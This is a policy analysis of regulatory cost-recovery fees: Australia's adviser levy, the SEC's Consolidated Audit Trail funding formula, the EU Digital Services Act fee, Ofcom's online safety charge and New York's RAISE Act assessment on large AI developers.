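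ASIC's *2025–26 CRIS* (2026), its yearly statement of the costs it will recover, estimated the subsector's cost at A$48.7m and the charge at A$3,037 per adviser. Minimum fees cover part of that cost, and the charge has to raise the remaining A$45.0m or so. Spread over 28,000 advisers, that would be A$1,606 each, so the fall in adviser numbers accounts for almost half of the charge. If another 1,000 advisers left and the cost stayed the same, the rest would pay about A$220 more each.

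ASIC's costs do not necessarily fall when advisers leave. Around A$30m of the A$48.7m will go to enforcement and surveillance, according to Professional Planner. An investigation can continue after the firm involved has closed, and the remaining advisers then pay for it.

| Year | ASIC's first estimate per adviser | Final charge per adviser | Bill for a firm with four advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
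| 2022–23 | A$3,217 | A$2,818 | A$12,772 |
| 2023–24 | A$2,878 | A$2,691 | A$12,264 |
| 2024–25 | A$2,314 | A$2,398 | A$11,092 |
| 2025–26 | A$3,037 | due December 2026 | A$13,648 (estimate) |

The figures for 2022–23 and 2023–24, from Professional Planner and Dew's *ASIC confirms finalised industry funding levy* (2024), show that the charge can fall even while the profession shrinks, if ASIC spends less on the subsector.

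The fall in adviser numbers also explains little of the latest increase. The register has lost only about 1% of its advisers since the previous year's estimate, while the subsector's cost is due to rise by 22%. ASIC attributes the rise mainly to more enforcement work, according to SMS Magazine's *ASIC advisory levies rise materially* (2026). The charge per adviser rises by 27%, faster than the cost, because the A$1,500 minimum stays the same and all of the extra money has to come from the charge per adviser.

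Firms also find out late what they owe. ASIC published its estimate for 2025–26 on 13 July 2026, two weeks after the year ended. ASIC says it will publish the final levies in December and send invoices between January and March 2027. Its first estimate for 2022–23 was A$399 too high, and its estimate for 2024–25 was A$84 too low.

### The freeze and the review

The Coalition government then in office froze the levy in 2021 and 2022 because enforcement costs were rising and fewer advisers were left to pay them. The public budget presumably covered the resulting shortfall in ASIC's funding. The Treasury later reviewed the funding model, and the government resumed it without changes.

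Charging by income, as the FCA does for advisers, would not have lowered the average bill, because that average is always the subsector's cost divided by the number of advisers. It would have moved some of the cost from new and part-time advisers to the highest earners, which might have kept some of the new and part-time advisers in business. Only lower costs, more payers or public money could have reduced the total burden on those who stayed.

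Advisers now also pay for the Compensation Scheme of Last Resort, which pays clients when a firm that owes them compensation cannot. The levy is A$100 per firm plus A$1,295 per adviser, according to ASIC. ASIC must cap the subsector's yearly total at A$20m, although it estimated the cost at A$70.1m. A special levy is to follow, and advisers might have to pay another A$20m of it, or about A$1,300 each, according to SMS Magazine's *Higher ASIC levy will jeopardise advisers* (2026).

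The FAAA, the advisers' trade body, calculates in its *Statement on ASIC Funding Levy* that government levies could reach well over A$5,000 per adviser in the year. It calls the compensation charges "a crippling cost" for a sector of small businesses. That seems overstated for an established practice. ASIC's charge and the two compensation charges total about A$5,650 per adviser, and an adviser with 100 clients could recover that by charging each client about A$56 more. An adviser with 20 clients would have to add about A$282, so the complaint is much stronger for new advisers.

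### What the audit trail cost

The Consolidated Audit Trail dates from the "flash crash" of 2010, when almost $1tn of American share value vanished within minutes. In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA to build a single database that regulators could use to trace any order from start to finish. The exchanges and FINRA own the database jointly through a company called CAT LLC and set its budget. Brokers must report their orders to it, but they are represented only on an advisory committee that has no vote.

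The SEC approved the owners' plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail on 15 November 2016, expecting the system to cost at most $65m to build and $55m a year to run. By the end of 2022 the owners had spent $518m building it, and by 2023 it cost nearly $200m a year to run. These figures come from the appeals court's judgment on the funding formula, *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Judge Brasher, 2025).

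The 2016 plan required both the owners and the brokers to pay but did not set each side's share. The SEC left that to later proposals, which took seven years.

### From message traffic to executed shares

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) describes the original formula, which set fees on two bases. Exchanges, FINRA and private trading venues would pay according to their market share. Brokers would pay according to message traffic, meaning the number of new orders, changes and cancellations they report. The plan sorted each group into tiers, and every firm in a tier would pay the same fixed fee. It also required the most active payers to pay broadly comparable fees, counting affiliated firms together.

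CAT LLC proposed, withdrew and refiled several versions. The version that the SEC finally approved in 2023, the fifth by the court's count, used executed shares, the number of shares that change hands, with options contracts converted into shares. Each trade has three payers: the broker that executes it for the buyer, the broker that executes it for the seller, and the exchange or FINRA. Each owes:

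- fee = executed shares × one-third × the fee rate

The fee base matters most to market makers, which continually offer to buy and sell and revise their prices many times a second. They send far more messages per completed trade than a broker whose customers' orders usually get filled.

In a hypothetical example, brokers must pay $100m a year between them. A market maker sends 25% of brokers' messages and executes 15% of their shares, while a small broker sends 0.001% of the messages and executes 0.002% of the shares. The top tier has 20 firms, which share $70m of the bill, and the bottom tier has 1,000, which share $3m.

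| Formula | Large market maker | Small broker |
|---|---|---|
| Message traffic, in tiers | $3.5m | $3,000 |
| Message traffic, in proportion | $25m | $1,000 |
| Executed shares | $15m | $2,000 |
| Executed shares, if the exchanges and FINRA pass on their third | $22.5m | $3,000 |

Among the formulas that charge the market maker for its trading, tiers are by far the cheapest for it, because it pays the same as the other 19 firms in the top tier, some of which may send a small fraction as many messages. Without tiers, it would pay more under a charge on messages than under a charge on executed shares. It would pay nothing under a fee based on market share unless it also ran a trading venue.

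The small broker's bill is minor under every formula. If it sends its customers' orders to another firm to execute, it gets no CAT bill under the executed-share formula, though the other firm may pass the cost on.

Message counts probably track the cost more closely, because the database has to process cancelled orders as well as completed trades. But a charge per message penalises firms for updating their prices, and under the plan, its owners were to avoid fees that would harm market quality. Executed shares are easier to count, and the SEC considers them a reasonable proxy for the cost a firm imposes.

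### Who could pass the cost on

On 6 September 2023 the SEC approved the executed-share formula, with commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissenting. Brokers would pay two-thirds of the running costs, and the exchanges and FINRA would pay the other third. Brokers would also repay two-thirds of the eligible past costs, which the owners had funded with loans to CAT LLC. The owners would cover their own third by cancelling some of those loans.

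The order also let the owners charge their third to their members, the brokers. The SEC calculated that brokers would bear 77% of the cost if only FINRA did this, and all of it if every exchange did too. In July 2025 FINRA began charging brokers $0.000005 for each share traded off-exchange, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Updates Fees for Stock Trade Tracking System* (2025), a summary of its filing. FINRA expected to owe about $7.3m for the half-year and to collect about $8.1m. It warned in the filing that trading off-exchange could become more expensive than trading on an exchange if the exchanges paid their own share instead of charging it to brokers.

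Peirce and Uyeda objected that the formula would give the owners, who set the budget, little reason to keep it down if they could pass on all of it. The SEC replied that the owners had watched costs while paying all of them and would continue to do so while paying a third. The SEC also had a partial safeguard from 2020, which reduces what the owners can recover from brokers if the owners miss deadlines for finishing the system.

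### The court's ruling

The American Securities Association, a trade body for financial firms, and the market maker Citadel Securities asked the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia to overturn the order. The court did so on 25 July 2025, on two grounds.

The court held that the SEC had not justified letting the owners pass on their whole share. All the earlier rules required both owners and brokers to pay, and the SEC had abandoned that principle without explaining why. It had also failed to consider what would happen if brokers paid everything. The SEC's answer about incentives assumed that the owners would bear a third of the cost, but the order allowed them to avoid it. The SEC argued that it could reject unfair fees when the owners filed them, but such fees take effect on filing, and nobody can challenge in court an SEC decision to let one stand.

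The other ground was the SEC's economic analysis, which relied on the agency's 2016 study even though the system had cost about eight times as much to build as that study's highest estimate.

The court did not rule that charging brokers two-thirds of the cost was unfair or that executed shares were the wrong base, and it left open whether the audit trail itself was lawful. It called the choice of remedy close, but cancelled the order partly because brokers could not sue the exchanges to get their money back. The ruling took effect on 1 December 2025, after the court delayed it to give the SEC time to respond.

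### The formula returns

CAT LLC stopped sending invoices to brokers in late November 2025. By then it had already asked the SEC to approve nearly the same formula again, and on 16 March 2026 the SEC did so. Brokers still pay two-thirds, on the same base. The new version differs from the old one in two ways:

- CAT LLC's own proposal bars the exchanges and FINRA from creating a new fee to pass on their third, but they may still raise their existing fees, subject to the usual review.
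- The SEC added an end date, so nobody may bill brokers under the formula after 31 March 2028.

The ban on a new fee probably does little to change who pays FINRA's share. FINRA gets most of its money from its members' fees, so they will pay for most of its share even without a new fee. The ban may matter more for the exchanges, which compete for orders and risk losing business if they raise their prices.

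Citadel Securities, brokers' trade bodies, FINRA and the exchanges run by Cboe all argued that the SEC should finish its review of the whole system before settling the funding. FINRA and Cboe suggested a temporary formula in the meantime, and the SEC adopted one. FINRA also had its own reason to object, because it owes the regulator's third of the fee on every off-exchange trade, and those charges made up 36% of the owners' total in late 2025.

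From May to December 2026 the new rate is only $0.000001 per executed share, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). A broker on one side of a billion executed shares owes at most $1,000, while FINRA's trading fee on a billion shares sold in small orders is $195,000. The CAT rate will probably have to rise. FINRA's 2025 figures imply that brokers were paying on about 750bn shares a month, counting both sides of each trade. At that volume the new rate would raise about $6m in eight months, roughly a tenth of two-thirds of the system's budget.

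### Who causes the cost

The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities sued again, and on 2 April 2026 they asked the court to suspend the new order. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) supported them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), which argues against the two-thirds share.

SIFMA argues that brokers do not cause two-thirds of the cost, because the owners and the SEC decide what the system collects and how it works. The SEC argues that trading activity drives the cost. Recent budgets support SIFMA's argument. The budgeted running cost fell from $248m in 2025 to about $156m in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), while share trading grew faster than FINRA had expected. The savings came from changes to the system. For example, SEC (2026) allowed the owners to delete data more than three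 years old and to stop some processing. Trading volume affects the cost of a given system, but the system's design seems to matter more.

SIFMA also says that regulators get most of the benefit because they are the ones who use the data. The SEC answers that brokers benefit from a well-policed market. Neither side quantifies these benefits, and GAO had the same difficulty with food inspection.

SIFMA's remaining complaint is about what brokers spend on reporting to the system. In 2016 the SEC expected this to be $1.5bn a year, about ten times what the system now costs to run. The SEC refused to count that spending because the formula divides only the owners' costs. This limit is simple, but it leaves out most of what brokers pay for the audit trail.

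The SEC's main reason for equal thirds is that a buyer, a seller and a market regulator are the three main parties to a trade. SIFMA is right that the number of parties does not measure what each one costs. It proposed that brokers pay for taking data into the system and the owners pay for everything afterwards, which would at least charge each group for costs it has some influence over. The SEC prefers its own split because it is simple and does not favour one trading venue over another, but SIFMA correctly points out that other fixed splits would be just as simple.

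### What the objections achieved

Neither formula changed much. Australia gave advisers two years of relief through its freeze, then went back to charging per adviser, at A$2,818. The SEC approved the executed-share formula again less than eight months after the court struck it down. American brokers gained an end date and a ban on one kind of pass-through fee, and pressure over costs may have helped shrink the audit trail's budget.

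The two complaints needed different remedies. In Australia, a shrinking number of advisers shared the bill, and a different fee base could only have redistributed it among them. In the American case the fee base was not shrinking, and the dispute was over how to split costs between the firms that control the budget and the firms that pay most of it. Giving brokers votes on CAT LLC's budget would have addressed the court's concern about incentives without changing the formula.

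Brokers can also pass a charge on more easily than Australian advisers can. Every broker pays the same rate for each share it executes, so it can add the fee to its prices without losing business to competitors. Australian advisers all face the same charge too, but each has to spread it over a limited number of clients, and nobody knows the final amount until after the year ends.

Both governments turned to public money when the dispute became hard to settle. Australia did so for two years. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay its own costs of running it with money from Congress (SEC, 2026). It will accept comments until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Brokers would still have to report their trades at their own expense. They and their customers might still pay for the system indirectly, because American law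 requires the SEC to recover its yearly budget through a fee on sales of securities. That fee depends on the value of the shares sold, not their number, so the cost would shift towards people who sell expensive shares.

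## Charges on online platforms by users, profit and revenue, 2022 to 2026

Banks and brokers usually have income or assets roughly in proportion to the business they do, but an online platform can have 100 million users and lose money every year. The choice between users, profit and revenue can therefore decide whether a platform pays anything. The European Union divides its oversight costs among platforms according to their number of users and limits each firm's bill according to its profit. The United Kingdom bases its charges on revenue.

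The EU's fee comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on illegal and harmful content online. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and supervises them across the EU, much as the European Central Bank supervises large banks. National authorities supervise smaller services, which do not pay the fee.

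The Commission supervised 22 platforms and two search engines at the end of 2025. It added WhatsApp in January 2026. In August it added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, and classed ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### How the Commission divides its costs

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how the charges are calculated. Each year the European Commission estimates what its supervision will cost the following year, including staff, studies, software and outside experts. It must charge platforms the full estimated amount.

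Each service then gets a coefficient that depends on its monthly users in the EU. The coefficient is 1 for a service with 45 to 54.9 million users and rises by 0.2 for each further 10 million, so a service with 100 million users has a coefficient of 2. The first division is:

- basic amount = estimated costs × (the service's coefficient × the fraction of the year it was designated) ÷ the sum of the same product for all services

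This is close to a proportional charge per user with no minimum fee, but the cap changes it considerably. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year. If a provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the Commission uses the whole group's profit. A provider that made a loss pays nothing. Press reports sometimes describe the 0.05% cap as the rate.

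When capped providers do not pay their full share, the Commission divides the remainder among the other providers in proportion to their coefficients. If that pushes another provider over its cap, the Commission repeats the step until it has allocated the full amount.

Suppose the Commission needs €10m from three firms that run one service apiece. Two have 100 million users each, and one of those two makes a loss.

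| Firm | Monthly users | Worldwide profit | Cap | Share by users alone | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable | 100m | €40bn | €20m | €4m | €7.5m |
| Loss-making | 100m | none | €0 | €4m | €0 |
| Smaller | 50m | €5bn | €2.5m | €2m | €2.5m |

The profitable firm covers two-thirds of the loss-making firm's €4m and the smaller firm covers one-third. This would raise the smaller firm's bill to €3.33m, but its cap is €2.5m, so the profitable firm also pays the remaining €0.83m. The profitable firm ends up paying 88% more than its share by users, while the loss-making firm, which has the same number of users, pays nothing.

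The method works only if the platforms' owners make enough profit in total. To collect the €54.8m it charged in 2025, the Commission needed providers with combined worldwide profits of at least €110bn. The largest technology companies earn far more than that, so a shortfall is unlikely.

### The amounts charged

Two European Commission reports, both titled *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025, 2026), give the totals. Platforms pay in advance, so the fees charged in one year cover the next year's costs.

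| Year charged | Year of the costs | Estimate charged to platforms | Actual cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | €45.2m | €45.8m | €0.5m too little |
| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2m | €42.6m | €15.7m too much |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8m | not yet known | not yet known |

The Commission collected too much in 2024 partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will deduct the surplus from its 2026 fees, which benefits the firms that pay in 2026, including any that paid nothing in 2024.

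Taxpayers, through the general EU budget, covered only €3.6m of the €46.1m the Commission spent on the DSA in 2025. That money paid for tasks such as policy guidance and monitoring national laws.

The 2023 regulation requires the Commission to report what it charged each provider, but the Commission's 2025 and 2026 reports give only totals. The best figures for individual firms come from the press and cover the first year. Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) cited unnamed sources on the Commission's preliminary calculations, under which Amazon and X would pay nothing, and Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta would together pay about €31m, or 69% of the total. Snap, which owns Snapchat, confirmed that it would pay nothing. The Verge gave reported fees of €11m for Meta and €3.9m for TikTok.

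These figures suggest that Meta paid exactly its cap. Its 2022 profit was $23.2bn, and 0.05% of that is €11.0m at the exchange rate Bloomberg used. If Meta was at its cap, firms still below theirs covered what Amazon and X did not pay. The most likely of these is Alphabet, whose fee of about €20m was well under its cap of about €28m. Charging Amazon and X would have cut Meta's fee only if it had brought Meta's share based on user numbers below €11m.

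### Should a loss-making platform pay nothing?

Meta objected that firms with losses pay nothing "even if they have a large user base or represent a greater regulatory burden", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok launch legal case against EC over Digital Services Act* (2024). This argument is strong if a fee should reflect cost. According to Bloomberg's figures, X paid nothing towards the first year's bill. In December 2025 it received the first fine under the DSA, €120m, and a month later the Commission opened an investigation into its AI chatbot, Grok. Investigations take staff time whether or not the firm makes money. The Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings by the end of 2025, and a platform's profit is a poor predictor of whether it faces one.

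The cap is based instead on ability to pay. It spares services such as Wikipedia, a designated platform run by a charity, and avoids adding to the losses of a firm already in trouble. But a single year's profit is a poor measure of what a large firm can afford. Amazon had revenue of $514bn in 2022 and made a loss mainly because its stake in the carmaker Rivian fell in value, which had nothing to do with its European shop or its ability to pay a few million euros. Averaging over several years, as FINRA does to smooth its income assessment, would have avoided this result.

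Basing the cap on the whole group's profit prevents a firm from lowering it by moving profit from its European subsidiary to another country. The Commission also argues that a platform can draw on its group's money. But a loss anywhere in the group can reduce the fee to zero.

Both objections to the fee had been raised before. The Commission received 11 responses when it consulted on its draft rules in the winter of 2022–23. Most raised recurring points, including profit as a measure and the inconsistent ways platforms count users, according to the European Parliament's *Detailed methodologies and procedures regarding the supervisory fees charged by the Commission*.

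### The judgments of September 2025

Meta and TikTok each sued over their 2023 fees. Particle.news' *Meta and TikTok Challenge EU Supervisory Fee Under Digital Services Act* reports that Meta told the court that using the parent company's accounts made its fee unclear. TikTok argued that the Commission had counted people twice if they used two devices. It also challenged the use of group profit, the transfer of fees above a capped firm's limit to other firms, the way the Commission estimated its staff costs, and the procedure.

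The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled both fee decisions on 10 September 2025. Its reasoning in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) depends on how the Commission counted users. Platforms had reported numbers calculated in different ways, and some had claimed confidentiality. The Commission therefore used data from two market research firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and applied one method to every service. It described that method in an annex to each firm's fee decision.

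The court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data to count users. Each service's fee depends on how its number of users compares with the others', so a consistent count matters more than an exact one. But the DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for the fee in a delegated act, which is a general rule made under powers in a law. The Commission consults national experts before making one, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. A fee decision is an implementing act, which applies existing rules to a firm. The court held that the user count is an essential part of the fee, so the Commission could not put the method in an annex that was not subject to that scrutiny.

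The court found no error in the duty to pay, and repaying the money at once could have left the Commission without funds for supervision. It therefore kept the annulled decisions in effect for a limited time, and TikTok and Meta got no refund.

The Commission told Reuters that the court had confirmed its method was sound and required "a purely formal correction", as Foo reported in *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*. That description is fair for the common count of users but too strong for the rest of the formula, because the court did not examine the complaints about group profit or the transfer of capped shares once it had found one reason to annul TikTok's fee.

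Even if the platforms won on all those points, loss-making firms would still not have to pay. The DSA itself limits each firm's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so only the EU's lawmakers can remove that limit. If a court barred the Commission from shifting amounts above the cap to other firms, the Commission would collect less, and Amazon and X would still have owed nothing for 2023.

### What has happened since

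The court gave the Commission up to 12 months from the day the judgment becomes final. The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the higher court, on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*, so the deadline was not September 2026. Both appeals were still pending at the end of March 2026.

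The Commission had not adopted a delegated act setting out the missing method for counting users by 10 November 2026 either, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). In May 2025, before the judgments, it said it would propose a change to the fee rules by the end of June, according to Newman (2025) in *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change*. By February 2026 it had given the counting method a lower priority, as Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*.

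The Commission set new fees in late 2025, and all the providers paid on time. The number of lawsuits grew, and by the end of March 2026 there were 11 open cases, six of them about the 2025 fees. Google, Meta and TikTok are each contesting more than one year's fee. Amazon, which apparently owed nothing in the first year, is now suing over its 2025 fee, as are the fashion retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat.

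A separate case about Stripchat shows how much user counts can vary. Its owner reported about 31 million monthly users in the EU in 2023, after removing the 49% of visitors who, it said, had looked at one page and left. The Commission thought that its data already excluded most such visitors and arrived at about 62 million. The owner later revised its figure to about 37 million. The fee and the extra duties apply from 45 million users, so the firm would have avoided both under its own figures, whereas its coefficient was 1.2 under the Commission's. On 14 October 2026 the General Court held that the Commission could reject the owner's adjustment as long as it explained why.

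ChatGPT's fee for 2026 will cover at most a few weeks, because a designation takes effect four months after the Commission notifies the firm. Its first full year will be 2027. Under the profit cap, if OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports a loss for 2026, it will owe nothing for 2027, however many people in the EU use the service. The other providers will pay its share.

### Ofcom's charge on worldwide revenue

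Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers many of the same harms. The Act makes larger providers pay for this work and uses a different tariff base, qualifying worldwide revenue. This is what a provider earns in every country from the parts of its services that the Act regulates. A company that sells both phones and a video service would count only the video revenue.

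In a policy statement of June 2025, Ofcom recommended that only providers with at least £250m of this revenue should pay, leaving the final decision on the threshold to the government. It also proposed to exempt any provider that earns less than £10m from the UK. It expected a rate of about 0.02% to 0.03% and planned to charge the first fees for 2026/27. As with the FCA's fees, the rate depends on Ofcom's costs and the total revenue that providers report.

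At 0.025%, a provider with £250m of qualifying revenue would owe £62,500 and one with £10bn would owe £2.5m. Losses do not reduce the fee, so a platform with £1bn of revenue and a £2bn loss would owe £250,000, the same as a profitable one with equal revenue.

Ofcom charges on worldwide revenue, but it is not obvious why a British regulator's fee should depend on sales in other countries. Suppose two providers each have £1bn of worldwide revenue, but one earns £500m of it in the UK and the other earns £50m. At 0.025% of worldwide revenue, each owes £250,000, which is 0.05% of the first firm's UK revenue and 0.5% of the second's. If Ofcom raised the same £500,000 in proportion to UK revenue, the first would owe about £455,000 and the second about £45,000. A charge on UK revenue would better match the benefit each firm gets from the British market. It may also better match Ofcom's costs, if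 firms with more British business need more of its attention.

The main argument for using worldwide revenue is that it is easier to check than British revenue. An online firm can sell advertising to a British shop through an Irish subsidiary, and an advertiser may pay one price for a campaign in ten countries. Someone then has to decide how much of that money is British, and each firm has a reason to choose a low figure. A worldwide total avoids that decision, though firms must still separate regulated services from the rest. It is also a better measure of a firm's ability to pay.

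The fee is based on worldwide revenue, but firms with little UK revenue are exempt, so the amount owed jumps at the exemption threshold. A provider with £20bn of qualifying worldwide revenue would pay nothing if it earned £9.9m of that in the UK, but about £5m, or half its UK revenue, if it earned £10.1m. Few firms will be near the threshold, but one that was could find it cheaper to reduce its UK business than to pay. Capping the fee as a share of UK revenue would remove the problem.

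Worldwide revenue also becomes harder to defend as a basis for fees as more countries use it, because each regulator counts the same sales. If 20 regulators each charged 0.025%, together they would take 0.5% of a firm's revenue. The EU's formula avoids most of this double counting because it divides costs among platforms according to their users in the EU and uses worldwide figures only to cap the fee.

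### Users, profit and revenue for a firm that is still growing

We can compare the bases using the three invented platforms from the EU example. Suppose their worldwide revenues are €150bn for the profitable firm, €10bn for the loss-making one and €20bn for the smaller one, and the regulator again needs €10m.

| Firm | By users | By profit | By revenue | EU formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable | €4.0m | €8.9m | €8.3m | €7.5m |
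| Loss-making | €4.0m | €0 | €0.6m | €0 |
| Smaller | €2.0m | €1.1m | €1.1m | €2.5m |

A charge based on user numbers treats the first two firms alike and is the harshest on the one that is losing money. Its €4m charge is 0.04% of its revenue, 15 times the profitable firm's effective rate. But €4m is a small sum for a company with €10bn of sales, and many platforms lose money because their investors are paying for growth. User numbers are probably the best of the three guides to how much harm a social network could do. They are a worse guide for a service whose main customers are other businesses, since one business customer may pass the service on to millions of people.

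Profit is the weakest basis for charging a fast-growing firm. It can stay at zero for years while the firm's reach and its regulator's workload increase, and the firm can partly control it through spending. When the firm becomes profitable, its fee may jump from nothing to several million euros in one year.

Revenue is a reasonable compromise because it rises with the business, but it has two faults for new firms. A service that is free while it builds an audience has little revenue to charge. The figures are also out of date by the time the regulator uses them. If a firm's revenue doubles every year and its fee is based on figures from two years earlier, it pays on a quarter of its current revenue, and its older, slower-growing competitors make up the difference. The EU's count of users is more current, because the Commission uses the data available on 31 August of the year in which it charges.

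A small minimum fee would fix the oddest result of the EU's method, that large loss-making firms pay nothing, while keeping the cap on larger bills. If each of the 24 services designated at the end of 2025 had paid €250,000, the Commission would have raised €6m, or 11% of that year's total. A loss-making firm with €10bn of revenue could easily afford this, though the Commission would need to exempt charities.

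## Laws and proposals that would charge AI developers, 2023 to 2026

From 1 January 2027, New York will bill large AI developers for the cost of overseeing them. It will apparently be the first government to do so under a law written for AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act covers AI models powerful enough to contribute to a disaster, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which already supervises banks and insurers, will collect the money.

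Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), will receive the reports.

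### The assessment clause

DFS must charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the "operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs", of administering the Act, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not say to what. Revenue, computing power and the number of models would all fit the wording, and equal shares might too.

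The Act also has no rate, minimum fee or cap, and a loss-making developer gets no relief. The only limit on the total is the cost of the work. Penalties for breaking the Act can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one, but the Act has no provision for deducting them from the assessments. The FCA deducts part of its fines from the fees it charges.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the first version, she complained that it imposed duties on developers "without adequate specificity". The amended Act is more specific about most things, but not about the fee.

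DFS can fill the gap, because the Act lets the new office make rules to carry it out. It will also need data on the developers' size. Every two years a large developer must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the Act does not require the statement to include revenue, users or computing power. The office may ask for more. If it does not, all it will know about each developer's size is that its revenue exceeded $500m. Charging every developer the same amount would then be easiest, but it would burden the smallest one most.

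No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without "paying the required share". If a developer pays late, the office may hold a hearing and then levy an amount equal to the assessments owed. The wording leaves unclear whether that amount is the overdue bill itself or an additional penalty, which would double the cost. A developer that fails to file its statement can also owe $1,000 a day, so avoiding the fee by staying off the register could be expensive.

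The large developers will also pay for some oversight of other firms. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic reports on their models and report serious incidents, and members of the public can report incidents too. Only large developers pay the assessment that covers the cost of administering all of this.

### A threshold and a tariff base

The Act uses size as a threshold, to decide who pays. It does not use size as a tariff base, to decide how much.

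The RAISE Act has two thresholds. A company becomes a frontier developer if it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is a rough guide to what a model might be able to do. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500m in the previous calendar year, which is closer to a test of whether the company can afford the extra duties.

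The first version of the Act relied on spending instead. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes a threshold of $100m in total computing costs for training frontier models. A laboratory that had spent $2bn on training and earned $50m would have faced the strictest duties under that test, but now has only the basic duties and pays no assessment, though its models may be as capable as those of the firms that pay.

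A supermarket chain with $30bn of sales that trained one model above the limit would be in the opposite position. The test counts the whole group's revenue from all its businesses. This stops a company from escaping by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of how much AI a company sells.

A developer's fee jumps when it crosses a threshold, and the size of the jump depends on the tariff base. Suppose the office employs 20 people at $250,000 each, for a total cost of $5m a year. Four large developers with combined revenue of $99.5bn share that cost. A fifth developer's revenue then grows from $499m to $501m.

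| Method of dividing the $5m | Fifth developer's bill at $499m | Fifth developer's bill at $501m |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| In proportion to revenue | $0 | About $25,000 |
| In proportion to revenue above $500m | $0 | About $50 |

The last method removes the cliff by charging only on revenue above the threshold, much as the FCA charges advisers only on income above £100,000. DFS could adopt it by rule if "pro rata" can mean in proportion to part of revenue, which seems a fair reading.

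### How the department charges insurers and banks

The way DFS already recovers its costs is the likeliest guide to what it will do. Section 206 of the state's Financial Services Law covers most of those costs. It opens with almost the same phrase as the RAISE clause, "operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs", as CounselStack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* shows. The drafters of the RAISE clause probably worked from section 206.

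But section 206 does specify a measure for insurers, which is the premiums each one wrote or received in New York during the previous calendar year, according to the New York State Senate's copy of the law. DFS divides the cost of regulating insurance in proportion to those premiums. If that cost is $100m and the insurers that pay it collect $50bn of premiums in the state, the rate is 0.2%. An insurer with $2bn of New York premiums would owe $4m, even if it collects another $20bn of premiums elsewhere.

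The charge applies only to insurers based in New York and to foreign insurers' American branches that are based there. A Connecticut company that also sold $2bn of insurance in New York would owe nothing under it.

DFS bills New York's life insurers for another set of expenses in proportion to the stocks and bonds they hold. The law bases this measure on each insurer's last annual statement and requires the superintendent, who heads DFS, to send a notice explaining the calculation.

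Other payers have less certainty about their share. Pharmacy benefit managers, which run prescription drug plans for health insurers and employers, pay "in such proportions as the superintendent shall deem just and reasonable", according to the New York State Senate's *Assessments*. Section 206 gives the superintendent the same discretion over what banks pay, and the department's rules for banks broadly combine a charge for supervisors' time with a charge based on the bank's size.

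New York's legislature named a measure for dividing costs among insurers, and expressly left the choice of measure to the superintendent for banks and pharmacy benefit managers. The RAISE clause does neither. A developer disputing its bill could argue that "pro rata" means a fixed proportion and that DFS had no authority to invent one. The department's power to make rules is a good answer, but it would be stronger if DFS published a rule before sending the first invoice.

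If DFS copied its method for insurers, it would divide oversight costs among developers in proportion to their revenue from New York. It could not charge only local firms, as it does with insurers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The Act instead covers any large developer whose models operate in the state.

The harder problem is deciding which revenue comes from New York. An insurance policy covers a driver or a house in a known place. A chatbot subscription has a billing address, which may be enough to locate the revenue. But a bank with offices in ten states may buy access to a model under a single contract and run its requests through a data centre in Virginia. Ofcom chose worldwide revenue partly to avoid this problem, and New York's revenue threshold also avoids it.

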